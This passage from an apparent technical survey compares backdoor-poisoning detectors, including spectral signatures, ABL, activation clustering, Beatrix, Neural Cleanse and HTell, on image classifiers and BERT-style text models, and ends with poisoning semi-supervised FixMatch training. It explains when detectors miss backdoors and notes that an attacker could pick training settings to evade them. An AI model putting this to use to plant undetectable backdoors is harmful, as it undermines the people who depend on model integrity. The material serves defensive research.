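Like STRIP, MM-BD needs a fixed output layer. It also needs inputs that can change smoothly, as pixels can. For text, Wang and colleagues suggest replacing gradient ascent with another search method, such as a genetic algorithm.

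### Loss early in training

A defender who controls the training can also track how quickly the model learns each example. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with nine attacks, each at a poisoning rate of 10%. The average loss fell faster on the poisoned examples than on the clean ones in every case. For six of the attacks, the average loss on the poisoned examples was almost zero after two epochs (passes through the training data). A trigger always appears with the same label, so it is easier to learn than the varied features of a real class.

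It might seem enough to delete the examples with the lowest loss after a few epochs, but Li and colleagues found that this works poorly. Some poisoned examples have a high loss even when the average is low, and after about 20 epochs, many clean examples have a low loss too. Their method, ABL, therefore changes the training loss to stop clean examples from catching up:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\cdot\ell\big]$$

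The cross-entropy on one example is $\ell$, and $\gamma$ is a threshold, which Li and colleagues set to 0.5. Training lowers the loss as usual while it is above $\gamma$, but once the loss falls below $\gamma$, the sign flips and training raises it again. A loss of 0.5 means that the model gives the example's label a probability of about 61%. The loss on clean examples tends to stay near 0.5, while the loss on poisoned examples falls fast enough to get below it.

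After 20 epochs, ABL sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. On CIFAR-10, that is 500 of 50,000 images. At a poisoning rate of 10%, 5,000 images are poisoned, so ABL can isolate at most a tenth of them, but it doesn't need to find them all. For the rest of training, it raises the loss on the isolated examples so that the model unlearns the link between the trigger and the target class.

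ABL sets aside 1% of the examples even if the whole dataset is clean. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) distinguishes defences that test an explicit "no attack" hypothesis from those that don't. MM-BD tests such a hypothesis. ABL only ranks the examples, which can help a defender clean a dataset they already distrust but can't show that the dataset is poisoned.

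ABL needs the model to learn the trigger faster than it learns the clean examples. It also needs each example's loss to be comparable throughout training. Cross-entropy on a given label is comparable because the label never changes. But a pseudo-label can change from one epoch to the next, and in SimCLR the loss on an image depends on which other images are in the batch. In either case, the loss may drop quickly for reasons unrelated to a trigger.

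### Spectral signatures

The other methods examine representations, which may differ between clean and poisoned examples even when a backdoored network gives both the same label.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for a direction in feature space that separates the two groups. They train a network on the suspect data and collect the representations $h(x_i)$ of all the examples with one label. They subtract the mean, $\bar h$, and find the direction in which the results vary most. This direction is the top singular vector, $v$, of the matrix whose rows are the centred representations. Each example's score is its squared projection on that direction:

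$$\tau_i=\big((h(x_i)-\bar h)\cdot v\big)^2$$

They do this for every label, remove the examples with the highest scores, and train a new network on the rest.

In one test, Tran and colleagues added a single grey pixel to pictures of planes and labelled them "bird". Adding these pictures to the clean birds raised the top singular value, which measures the variation along $v$, from 1,194 to 1,613. The second singular value rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. The method didn't work on the raw pixels. Tran and colleagues explain that training a classifier amplifies the trigger in the representations because the trigger alone is enough to predict the label. This explanation depends on supervised training, so it doesn't apply when the loss doesn't reward predicting the label.

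Whether $v$ points towards the poisoned examples depends on how many there are and how far they lie from the clean ones. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of the class's examples that are poisoned, and $d$ the distance between the mean representations of the two groups. The gap between the groups adds a variance of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)d^2$ along the line that joins the means. If the variance within each group is at most $\sigma^2$ in any direction, Tran and colleagues prove that the following is enough for the method to separate the groups almost completely:

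$$d^2\ge\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

This means a distance of at least $7.7\sigma$ for a class that is 10% poisoned, and at least $24.5\sigma$ for one that is 1% poisoned. A gap of $7.7\sigma$ adds a variance of about $5.4\sigma^2$ in the first class but only $0.6\sigma^2$ in the second. The direction of greatest variation in the second class may then be an ordinary difference between birds, such as their pose. The method therefore assumes that the poisoned examples cause the largest variation in their class.

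The defender also must set an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples. The method removes 1.5 times that limit from every class because it doesn't identify the target class. With a limit of 500, it would remove 7,500 images from CIFAR-10's ten classes, and at least 7,000 of them would be clean.

Newer versions still process the data one class at a time. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models of program code and computes a separate mean for each label. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses it in federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data. It also leaves the scores unsquared and flags only those far above the mean. This works if $v$ points towards the poisoned examples, but $-v$ is an equally valid singular vector, which would give the same examples scores far below the mean.

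### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, look for two groups within a class instead of a single direction. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Record the activations of the last hidden layer for every training example, and group them by class.
3. Reduce the activations in each class to a few dimensions with independent component analysis, because distances are less informative in very high dimensions.
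4. Split each class into two clusters with k-means, which places two centres and assigns each example to the nearer one.
5. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because k-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class. Chen and colleagues suggest several ways to decide whether a class is poisoned, the simplest of which is to compare the clusters' sizes. Clean classes tended to split roughly in half, whereas a class with 10% poisoned examples should split into clusters of about 10% and 90%.

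Another way to judge whether a class is poisoned is to compute the silhouette score of its clusters, which is high when examples lie much closer to their own cluster than to the other one. Chen and colleagues suggest treating the class as poisoned if the score exceeds a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, or a threshold based on trusted clean data if the defender has any.

The check that takes the most compute is to train a new network without the suspicious cluster and use it to classify that cluster. The new network should mostly classify real speed-limit signs as speed-limit signs, but if the cluster contains stop signs with a sticker, it should mostly classify them as stop signs, which also reveals the class they came from.

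Activation clustering assumes that the poisoned and clean examples in a class form two separate clusters. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that subtle triggers, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10, may not produce such clusters. Tran and colleagues also used single-pixel triggers on CIFAR-10, but found that the poisoned and clean examples separated along the top singular vector. The features may therefore contain a trace of the backdoor even when the clusters overlap.

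Both methods need class labels as well as separable features. Without labels, they would have to analyze the whole dataset at once, and the direction of greatest variation, or the best split into two clusters, would probably separate animals from vehicles rather than poisoned examples from clean ones.

### SCAn

Looking at one class at a time has another drawback: it doesn't show how much variation is normal. SCAn, the method of Tang and colleagues, estimates this from clean examples of all classes. It treats each representation as the sum of two parts:

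$$h(x)=\mu_t+e$$

The vector $\mu_t$ is the same for every example of class $t$, and $e$ is the variation between examples. In face recognition, $\mu_t$ would represent the person, and $e$ the pose, expression and lighting. SCAn assumes that $e$ has the same distribution in every class. This is plausible for faces or traffic signs, since anyone can smile and any sign can be in shadow, but less obvious for classes as different as cats and ships.

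If a class is poisoned, its examples should cluster around two centres, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. SCAn divides the class into two groups and measures how much better two centres fit than one:

$$J_t=\sum_{x}\Big[(h(x)-\mu_t)^{\top}S^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_t)-(h(x)-\mu_{j(x)})^{\top}S^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_{j(x)})\Big]$$

The sum runs over the examples in the class, $j(x)$ is the group to which SCAn assigns an example, and $S$ is the covariance matrix of the normal variation. Multiplying by $S^{-1}$ gives more weight to directions in which clean examples vary little, so even a small gap in such a direction can have a large effect on $J_t$. Two centres always fit at least as well as one, so SCAn compares $J_t$ across classes, again with the median and the MAD, and flags classes whose $J_t$ is far above the rest.

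Suppose the representation is a single number and the normal variance is 1. A class has 90 clean examples centred on 0 and 10 poisoned ones centred on 3, so the class mean is 0.3. Ignoring the normal variation, the statistic is $90\times0.3^2+10\times2.7^2$, or 81. If only 1 of the 100 examples is poisoned, the statistic falls to about 9, even though that example is just as far from the clean ones. Tang and colleagues estimate that SCAn needs about 50 poisoned inputs before it can reliably detect further ones while a model is in use.

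SCAn is designed for triggers that work only on images from one class. To learn such a backdoor, the model has to use the content of the image as well as the trigger. In a two-dimensional plot of the model's representations, the poisoned and clean examples were mixed together. SCAn can sometimes still separate them, but it needs class labels and some clean examples of each class.

### Beatrix

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, question two of SCAn's assumptions. Its statistic depends on a gap between the centres of the two groups, but this gap can be small when the trigger changes from image to image. SCAn also assumes that the features are normally distributed, but Ma and colleagues found that about 60% of the features they tested were not.

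Their method, Beatrix, examines which features are active together. A convolutional layer has many channels, each of which responds to a certain kind of pattern at different positions in the image. If each row of a matrix $V$ holds one channel's activations, the Gram matrix is

$$G=VV^{\top}$$

An entry of $G$ is large when two channels respond strongly at the same positions. For example, with only two positions, both channels might have activations of 2 and 0 on a clean image, so their entry is $2\times2+0\times0=4$. On a poisoned image, one channel might have activations of 2 and 0 and the other 0 and 2, so the entry is $2\times0+0\times2=0$. Each channel's average is 1 on both images, so averages alone would not distinguish the two images.

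Beatrix also computes versions of the Gram matrix that raise the activations to a higher power first, which gives more weight to the strongest ones. It then uses about 30 clean images of each class to find the median and the MAD of every entry. For a new input, it measures how far the entries fall outside the predicted class's normal range, which extends ten MADs on either side of the median. The average of these deviations is the input's score. The defender sets the threshold from clean images, for example at the 95th percentile of their scores.

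Thirty clean images are enough because the detector treats each entry of a layer's Gram matrix separately. For a layer with 512 channels, the matrix has 131,328 different entries, and 30 images are far too few to estimate how they all vary together.

Beatrix assumes that the trigger disturbs the usual pattern of activity for the predicted class, but it doesn't assume that all poisoned images contain the same trigger or form one cluster. This ties it to a classifier, because the model has to predict a class and the defender needs clean examples of that class for comparison.

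### What each method needs from training

Pan and colleagues list STRIP, ABL, spectral signatures, activation clustering and Beatrix as methods that need adapting to work on unlabelled data. The changes needed depend on the method.

| Method | Measured quantity | Assumption | What it needs from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Average entropy of predictions on blended copies of an input | The trigger works on any image, even a blended one | A fixed output layer with a posterior over classes |
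| MM-BD | Largest gap between a class's logit and the next-highest | Only a backdoor gives one class an unusually large gap | A fixed output layer and a loss that doesn't favour one class |
| ABL | Loss on each example early in training | The model learns the trigger faster than clean examples | A per-example loss that means the same thing throughout training |
| Spectral signatures | Squared projection on a class's top singular vector | Poisoned examples cause the largest variation in their class | Class labels and separable features |
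| Activation clustering | Size and separation of two clusters in each class | Poisoned and clean examples form separate clusters | Class labels and separable features |
| SCAn | How much better two centres fit a class than one | Normal variation is the same in every class | Class labels and features that separate relative to normal variation |
| Beatrix | Deviation from the predicted class's usual Gram matrix | The trigger disturbs which features are active together | A fixed output layer, class labels for the clean examples and separable features |

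## How reliable are these detectors on supervised classifiers?

Most of these detectors did well in their inventors' own tests. Tran and colleagues, for example, reported that spectral signatures removed many, and often all, of the poisoned examples. But each team chose its own attacks, poisoning rates and networks, so their results are hard to compare. Later studies ran several detectors on the same attacks, mostly on classifiers trained with cross-entropy on given labels. The detectors were built for this setting, so it gives them their best chance of working.

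### Seven attacks on one dataset

In their 2023 paper on ASSET, Pan and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a common image network, from scratch on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They then used seven existing detectors to look for the poisoned images. These included STRIP, activation clustering, spectral signatures, ABL, Beatrix, and Spectre, a version of spectral signatures based on robust statistics, which outliers distort less.

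The seventh, confusion training, trains a model on the suspect data mixed with clean images that have random labels. The random labels stop the model from learning what birds or ships look like, but a trigger still predicts its label. Examples whose labels the model still gets right are therefore suspicious.

Four of the attacks were dirty-label. BadNets adds a small patch, Blended lays a faint pattern over the whole image, WaNet warps the image, and ISSBA gives every image its own invisible trigger. The other three, Label-Consistent, Sleeper Agent and Narcissus, were clean-label. Pan and colleagues ran each attack at the poisoning rate from the paper that introduced it. The table gives the percentage of poisoned images each detector found, rounded to whole numbers, with poisoning rates in brackets.

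| Detector | BadNets (5%) | Blended (5%) | WaNet (10%) | ISSBA (1%) | Label-Consistent (1%) | Sleeper Agent (1%) | Narcissus (0.05%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 25 | 17 | 5 | 69 | 100 | 63 | 0 | 40 |
| Activation clustering | 90 | 65 | 8 | 11 | 91 | 76 | 0 | 49 |
| Spectral signatures | 96 | 100 | 1 | 0 | 80 | 88 | 0 | 52 |
| ABL | 85 | 93 | 28 | 55 | 87 | 73 | 0 | 60 |
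| Spectre | 97 | 100 | 1 | 80 | 100 | 99 | 0 | 68 |
| Beatrix | 94 | 68 | 82 | 73 | 91 | 70 | 12 | 70 |
| Confusion training | 99 | 98 | 96 | 97 | 100 | 95 | 0 | 84 |

The average true positive rate was 40.0% for STRIP, 51.9% for spectral signatures and 83.5% for confusion training. Spectral signatures found at least 80% of the poisoned images for four attacks and almost none for the other three, so their average is not close to their result on any one attack.

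On WaNet, spectral signatures did worse than random guessing. The true and false positive rates imply that the method flagged about 7,500 images, or 15% of the dataset. A random 15% would have included about 750 of the 5,000 poisoned images, but the method found only 32.

Spectral signatures and ABL each flagged about 1.5 times the true number of poisoned images in every test, which means that Pan and colleagues set the number to flag from the true poisoning rate. A defender has to guess that rate in practice, so the tests gave both methods an advantage. Activation clustering doesn't need a preset number, and it wrongly flagged 32% of the clean images on average.

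Almost every detector failed against Narcissus. ASSET, Pan and colleagues' own detector, found 92% of the 25 poisoned images, but Beatrix found only 3 and the others found none. One possible reason for the failures is that 25 images are very few. Another is that the Narcissus trigger acts on the model like a strong natural feature of the target class.

A separate test with 25 BadNets images helps tell these explanations apart. Spectral signatures found none of those either, so the small number of images could by itself explain their failure on Narcissus. But confusion training found 24 and ABL found 18, so the type of trigger must matter for these two methods. Pan and colleagues explain that ABL requires the loss on poisoned images to fall unusually early, which doesn't happen with Narcissus. In confusion training, the random labels disrupt the natural features of the target class, and the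 Narcissus trigger is too closely tied to those features to survive.

Even a detector with a high true positive rate may not find enough poisoned images to remove a backdoor. Pan and colleagues deleted the flagged images, trained a new model on the rest and measured the attack success rate again. Spectral signatures had flagged 95.6% of the BadNets images, but the 109 it missed still gave an attack success rate of 48.4%. ABL had flagged 93.4% of the Blended images, but the attack success rate only fell from 94.9% to 94.2%. In these tests, about 30 remaining poisoned images could be enough for an attack success rate above 30%.

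### The effect of the poisoning rate

Pan and colleagues repeated the BadNets attack at five poisoning rates. The detection rates below are calculated from their counts of the poisoned images that each detector missed.

| Detector | 0.05% (25 images) | 1% (500) | 5% (2,500) | 20% (10,000) | 50% (25,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 24 | 11 | 25 | 97 | 96 |
| Activation clustering | 12 | 17 | 90 | 89 | 97 |
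| Spectral signatures | 0 | 93 | 96 | 92 | 68 |
| ABL | 72 | 94 | 85 | 54 | 92 |
| Spectre | 8 | 95 | 96 | 98 | 99 |
| Beatrix | 48 | 97 | 94 | 99 | 99 |
| Confusion training | 96 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 0 |

The spectral signatures detector fails at the lowest poisoning rate, as its theory predicts. The 25 poisoned images make up about 0.5% of their class. At that share, Tran and colleagues' proof applies only if the average poisoned image lies about 35 standard deviations from the average clean one in feature space.

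At high poisoning rates, detection is difficult because poisoned images are no longer unusual. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so at a poisoning rate of 20%, the target class contains at least twice as many poisoned images as clean ones. A method that looks for a small group of outliers may then flag the clean images instead. Pan and colleagues also point out that clean and poisoned features become more alike as the rate rises.

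STRIP improved sharply between 5% and 20% poisoning, perhaps because a model that has seen more poisoned images responds to the trigger more reliably, even in a blend. Confusion training got worse instead and found nothing at 50%. Pan and colleagues suspect that its settings, which its inventors tuned for low rates, no longer suited the data. They don't give false positive rates for these tests, so some detectors with high percentages may also have flagged many clean images.

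Pan and colleagues conclude that most existing detectors work better at low poisoning rates. This seems to contradict the first column because they count the poisoned images left in the dataset. A detector that finds none of the poisoned images at a 0.05% poisoning rate leaves only 25, while one that finds 99% of them at a 20% rate leaves 100. This count is the better guide to whether a backdoor will survive, but the number of images needed depends on the attack. With Narcissus, 25 images gave an attack success rate of 99.7%.

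*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) tested defences on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, using several attacks and networks. After spectral signatures was applied, the average attack success rate was 41% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, 80% at 5% and 95% at 20%. These figures don't measure how many poisoned images the method found, so part of the increase may come from the attacks being stronger at higher poisoning rates even before the defence was applied.

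### Starting from a pretrained network

Few developers train every network from scratch. In transfer learning, they take a network already trained on another dataset and fine-tune it on their own data. The loss is still cross-entropy on given labels. The only differences are the starting weights and the number of layers that training can change.

Pan and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and fine-tuned either all the layers or only the last one on poisoned CIFAR-10 images. Spectral signatures had found 99.8% of the Blended images when the network was trained from scratch, but found 11.6% when only the last layer was fine-tuned.

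The poisoning rate was 5% in the first case and 20% in the second, but this difference explains very little of the drop. Pan and colleagues also ran Blended from scratch at 20%, and spectral signatures missed only 226 of the 10,000 poisoned images. At 20% in both cases, the share of poisoned images caught still falls from 97.7% to 11.6%. The table gives the same comparison for all seven detectors at a 20% poisoning rate.

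| Detector | BadNets, from scratch | BadNets, all layers tuned | Blended, from scratch | Blended, last layer tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 92 | 82 | 98 | 12 |
| Spectre | 98 | 85 | 100 | 69 |
| Activation clustering | 89 | 22 | 97 | 1 |
| Beatrix | 99 | 64 | 100 | 13 |
| STRIP | 97 | 92 | 83 | 67 |
| ABL | 54 | 60 | 50 | 49 |
| Confusion training | 100 | 95 | 63 | 0 |

The first four methods examine internal features, and all of them got worse. STRIP, which uses predictions, declined less. ABL, which uses the loss, hardly changed, but it had not done well on models trained from scratch either.

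The fine-tuning sets also had only about a tenth as many images as the full training set, so a 20% poisoning rate meant roughly 1,000 poisoned images instead of 10,000. The results can't show which kind of fine-tuning is harder for detectors, because Pan and colleagues used a different attack for each. They did this because Blended didn't work well when all the layers were tuned.

The structure of the network explains why its features reveal less after fine-tuning. A classifier's scores can be written as

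$$f(x)=W\,h(x)$$

where $h(x)$ is the representation of image $x$ and $W$ is the weight matrix of the last layer. When a developer tunes only the last layer, the poisoned labels can change $W$ but not $h$. Training therefore can't amplify the trigger in the representations, as spectral signatures require, because $h$ was fixed before the network saw any poisoned images. To $h$, a cat with a faint pattern over it is probably still mostly a cat.

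Spectral signatures flagged 30% of the dataset, so they would have found about 30% of the poisoned images if the features had contained no information about the trigger. They found only 11.6%, so they must have tended to score clean images higher than poisoned ones. Activation clustering did worse, flagging 47% of the clean images and 0.6% of the poisoned ones.

When all the layers are tuned, $h$ can change, but it may need to change less than a new network would because it already separates many kinds of objects. In two-dimensional plots of the features, Pan and colleagues saw more overlap between clean and poisoned images, known as entanglement, after fine-tuning than after training from scratch.

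Pan and colleagues suggest the same thing may happen with text. They poisoned 10% of a set of movie-review sentences and fine-tuned BERT on them. Activation clustering found 79.8% of the poisoned sentences but also flagged 18.1% of the clean ones, and the attack still succeeded 68.4% of the time after retraining. They didn't compare this with a BERT model trained from scratch, so pretraining is only a possible cause.

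Pretraining does not always defeat a detector either. When Pan and colleagues fine-tuned the last layer of a small vision transformer on STL-10, another ten-class image dataset, confusion training found 98.7% of the Blended images, although it had found none on CIFAR-10. Spectral signatures did badly on both datasets.

### How intensively the model trained on the poison

Two models can learn the same backdoor from the same kind of data but differ in how closely they fit that data. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) calls this closeness of fit "training intensity" and tests whether it affects model-level detection.

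The classifiers were versions of RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, fine-tuned to sort text into two classes. One dataset contained movie reviews and the other hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a whole sentence or an unusual sentence structure. The detectors tested were PICCOLO, DBS and a meta-classifier, a classifier that judges other models. It was trained to recognise backdoored models from summary statistics of their weights, using 100 example models, half of them with backdoors.

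First, Yan and colleagues checked the detectors on 140 sentiment classifiers from the TrojAI benchmark:

| Detector | Clean models judged correctly | Backdoored models judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 96% | 81% |
| DBS | 83% | 69% |
| Meta-classifier | 100% | 69% |

They then trained their own backdoored models at the usual training intensity, a higher one and a lower one. Two datasets, three triggers and three detectors gave 18 comparisons. In 12 of them, the backdoors were harder to detect when the intensity was either higher or lower than usual. The largest drop was on the hate-speech dataset, where the meta-classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%.

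Some results were poor even at the usual training intensity. PICCOLO caught 81% of the backdoored sentiment classifiers in the TrojAI benchmark but almost none of the backdoored movie-review models, even though the tasks are very similar. Yan and colleagues measured only how many backdoored models the detectors caught in these comparisons, so the effect of training intensity on false alarms is unknown.

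The loss surface explains why a change in either direction can make detection fail. PICCOLO and DBS can detect a backdoor only if the slope of the loss leads them to the real trigger and the loss there is low enough to look suspicious.

If a model has learned the backdoor only weakly, the loss may still fall toward the trigger but not get very low. For models with the sentence trigger, Yan and colleagues found a loss of about 5.0 at the real trigger in a weakly trained model, compared with about 0.6 in a normally trained one. A search could therefore find the real trigger and still not flag the model. This is a particular problem for DBS, which relies on a loss threshold.

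If a model has fitted the backdoor very closely, the loss at the trigger is low, but the model may respond only to that exact trigger. The loss surface is then nearly flat except for a narrow dip at the trigger, so over a wide area around it the gradient gives the search almost no information about which way to go.

The meta-classifier doesn't search for triggers. It fails instead because intensive training moves a model's weights further from their starting values, so their statistics differ from those of the models the meta-classifier learned from.

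Developers vary training intensity for ordinary reasons, such as cost, and an attacker who controls training could also choose an intensity to avoid detection. TrojAI's language models covered only a limited range of training settings, so its results provide little evidence about models trained outside that range.

### Other networks and datasets

Neural Cleanse needs a gradient that leads to a small trigger, and the network's architecture can also affect whether there is one. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, tested it on four large networks with 19 to 152 layers. For each network, they trained a clean and a backdoored model on CIFAR-10 and another pair on German traffic signs. The trigger was a simple patch covering 3.5% of the image, well within the range of sizes Neural Cleanse is meant to handle,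 and the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time in every case.

Neural Cleanse classified both models correctly in only one of the eight pairs, the 19-layer network on CIFAR-10. It flagged both models in two pairs and neither in the other five. The anomaly indices of the clean and backdoored models also became more alike as the networks got deeper. Qiu and colleagues suggest that deeper networks compute more abstract features, which makes the trigger harder to recover.

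Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, ran a much larger test of model-level detection, comparing their own detector, HTell, with existing ones on 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean image classifiers. HTell feeds random vectors instead of images into the last part of a classifier and checks whether one class responds unusually strongly. The idea is that a backdoor enlarges the region of feature space that the model assigns to the target class, so random vectors activate that class more strongly. BARBIE, another recent method, also needs no clean data but searches for anomalies by gradient descent.

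The table gives true and false positive rates in percent. A detection counted as a true positive only if the detector identified the correct target class, except for BARBIE, which doesn't identify the target class.

| Detector | MNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 100 / 0 | 53 / 18 | 54 / 13 | 61 / 16 |
| MM-BD | 60 / 23 | 32 / 26 | 40 / 15 | 20 / 16 |
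| BARBIE | 95 / 15 | 86 / 62 | 87 / 62 | 92 / 68 |
| HTell | 100 / 0 | 98 / 4 | 99 / 1 | 99 / 0 |

In Yu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, MM-BD flagged backdoored models only slightly more often than clean ones. It had done far better against patch and warping triggers in Yang and colleagues' tests on the same dataset. Yu and colleagues used many more attacks and architectures, which may explain the difference.

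Architecture alone had a large effect. In a separate test of ordinary supervised classifiers, using eight patch triggers on CIFAR-10, MM-BD found 87.5% of the backdoored EfficientNet models but only 6.25% of the backdoored GoogleNet models. It also wrongly flagged half of the clean GoogleNet models.

Yu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate for three sizes of ResNet. MM-BD found 9 of 48 backdoored models at a rate of 1%, 18 at 5% and 16 at 10%, so a higher rate didn't consistently make detection easier. For the largest network, it wrongly flagged 19 of the 20 clean models and caught only 23 of the 48 backdoored ones. HTell found 43, 46 and all 48 backdoored models at the same three rates.

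HTell's results are by far the best in the table, but they come from its inventors. Yu and colleagues did adjust the competing detectors' thresholds for each combination of dataset and architecture instead of using defaults. They also had to calibrate HTell, choosing its threshold and the distribution of its random vectors for each architecture using 570 other models, most of them backdoored. A defender with an unfamiliar architecture would have to build such a collection first.

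The reliability of methods that examine training data can also depend on the dataset. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) compared five existing defences on datasets that contain several backdoors at once. It reports that spectral signatures did best overall on CIFAR-10 but failed on German traffic signs.

Pan and colleagues also combined four attacks in one dataset. Spectral signatures then found 98.4% of the ISSBA images, up from none when ISSBA was the only attack, but also flagged 27.2% of the clean images. ABL found 55.2% of the ISSBA images when ISSBA was the only attack and none in the combined dataset.

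Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that about 73% used MNIST or CIFAR-10, while about 20% used the full ImageNet dataset. In their own experiments, most of the defences that had worked on smaller datasets failed on ImageNet, either leaving the backdoor in place or ruining the model's accuracy on clean images. Abad and colleagues kept each defence's default settings and acknowledge that this probably made several defences perform worse than they could have.

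In tests on groups of ten backdoored models, Neural Cleanse and two newer model-level detectors caught models with BadNets backdoors but missed those with Narcissus backdoors. Narcissus backdoors are therefore hard to detect from either the training images or the finished model.

Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets experiment ten times with the same network, dataset and poisoning rate. For more than half of the defences, the attack success rate after the defence was applied varied widely between runs. A small difference between two detectors in a single run may therefore be due to chance.

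### Changing the loss

All these changes left the loss function alone. Adversarial training changes it slightly. It still uses cross-entropy and the given labels, but computes the loss on a deliberately altered version of each input:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}-\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is a small change to the image $x$, $\epsilon$ limits its size, and $y$ is the given label. At each step, the algorithm searches for the $\delta$ that raises the loss most, then trains the model to predict $y$ despite that change. This is meant to make the model resistant to adversarial examples.

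Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that adversarial training makes some backdoors easier to plant. They put a simple clean-label trigger on 5% of the training images. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 64.1% of the time with ordinary training and 99.9% with adversarial training. On ImageNet, the success rate rose from 3.9% to 65.4%. Weng and colleagues explain that adversarial training teaches a model to ignore fragile details and rely on features that survive small changes, such as a visible patch. A NeurIPS meta-review (2020) of their paper favours a narrower conclusion, that adversarially trained models use different features and so learn clean-label triggers more easily.

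They also tested spectral signatures and activation clustering, and measured what share of the removed images were actually poisoned. With ordinary training and a dirty-label attack on CIFAR-10, that share was 81.6% for spectral signatures and 100% for activation clustering. With adversarial training and the clean-label attack, the shares fell to 50.1% and 48.2%.

The lower figures are no better than chance. A clean-label attack puts all its poisoned images in the target class, which makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10. If 5% of the dataset is poisoned, half of that class is poisoned, so random picks from it would be right 50% of the time. At a poisoning rate of 1%, they would be right 10% of the time, and the two methods scored 10.6% and 9.6%.

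Weng and colleagues changed both the attack and the training method, so their results don't show how much of the drop is due to adversarial training. They don't report detection results for a clean-label attack on an ordinary model, which would have separated the two effects.

After activation clustering removed the images it flagged from the ImageNet data, the attack success rate on an adversarially trained model fell from 65.4% to 11.9%. This drop was misleading, because the method had removed so many clean images that the new model rarely predicted the target class. Weng and colleagues found that the model recognised only 8% of clean images from that class, down from 38%.

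Neural Cleanse seemed to benefit from adversarial training. Weng and colleagues used the triggers it recovered to retrain models to ignore the backdoor. For a complex trigger on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate after this repair was 39.3% for the model first trained normally and 1.2% for the one first trained adversarially. The trigger recovered from the adversarially trained model also looked more like the real one. However, the attack again differed between the two models, and the experiment measured repair rather than detection.

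Label smoothing is a more common change to the loss, and arithmetic shows how it could affect a detector. Instead of training a model to give the correct class a probability of 1, a developer might aim for 0.91 and give each of the other nine classes 0.01. The lowest possible loss is then

$$-0.91\ln 0.91-9\times0.01\ln 0.01\approx0.50$$

For ABL to work, the loss on poisoned examples must fall below its threshold of 0.5. With this amount of smoothing, no example's loss could fall that low, however quickly the model learned the trigger. A defender who runs ABL controls the training, so they could raise the threshold or turn off the smoothing.

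Someone who receives a finished model can't do that. With ordinary cross-entropy, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the correct class's logit and the others grows. With the smoothed labels, the loss is lowest when the correct class's logit exceeds each of the others by $\ln(0.91/0.01)$, or about 4.5, and a larger gap increases the loss. Training then pushes clean and poisoned examples towards the same gap. MM-BD searches for the largest gap over all possible images, not just the training images, so the target class might still stand out, but this would have to be tested by experiment.

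## What changes when a model labels its own training data?

Semi-supervised training keeps the cross-entropy loss and the fixed list of classes, so the finished model is still a classifier with a posterior. But the model assigns most of the labels itself, and they can change during training.

FixMatch (Sohn et al., 2020) gives an unlabelled image a pseudo-label only if the model is confident enough, usually at least 95%, about a slightly altered copy. The model then trains to predict that label from a heavily distorted copy, which may have different colours or a part covered up. *Label-Efficient Dataset Pruning via Semi-Supervised Pseudo-Labeling* (2026) still uses FixMatch to label a dataset before choosing which examples to keep.

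In supervised training, each example's label is fixed, but in FixMatch both the label and the decision to use it depend on the model's current parameters.

### One poisoned image in training

Suppose an attacker whose backdoor target is "horse" adds a trigger to a picture of a horse and puts it among the unlabelled images. Early in training, the model gives "horse" a probability of 0.60, which is below the threshold, so the loss is zero and the image has no effect. Later, the model gives "deer" a probability of 0.96 and trains on the picture as a deer. Later still, it gives "horse" 0.97 and trains on it as a horse. This is the first time the trigger and the target label appear together, whereas in a supervised clean-label attack they would do so from the start.

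Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022), in *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, saw much the same order of events on CIFAR-10, with "horse" as the target. The pseudo-labels of the poisoned images moved towards "horse", and the attack success rate rose some time later. They explain that the model first recognises the horses by their ordinary features, which it has learned from the clean labelled images, and then learns that the trigger is an easier way to predict the same label. In their main tests, 100 poisoned images, or 0.2% of the training data, gave an attack success rate of 88.1% with FixMatch.

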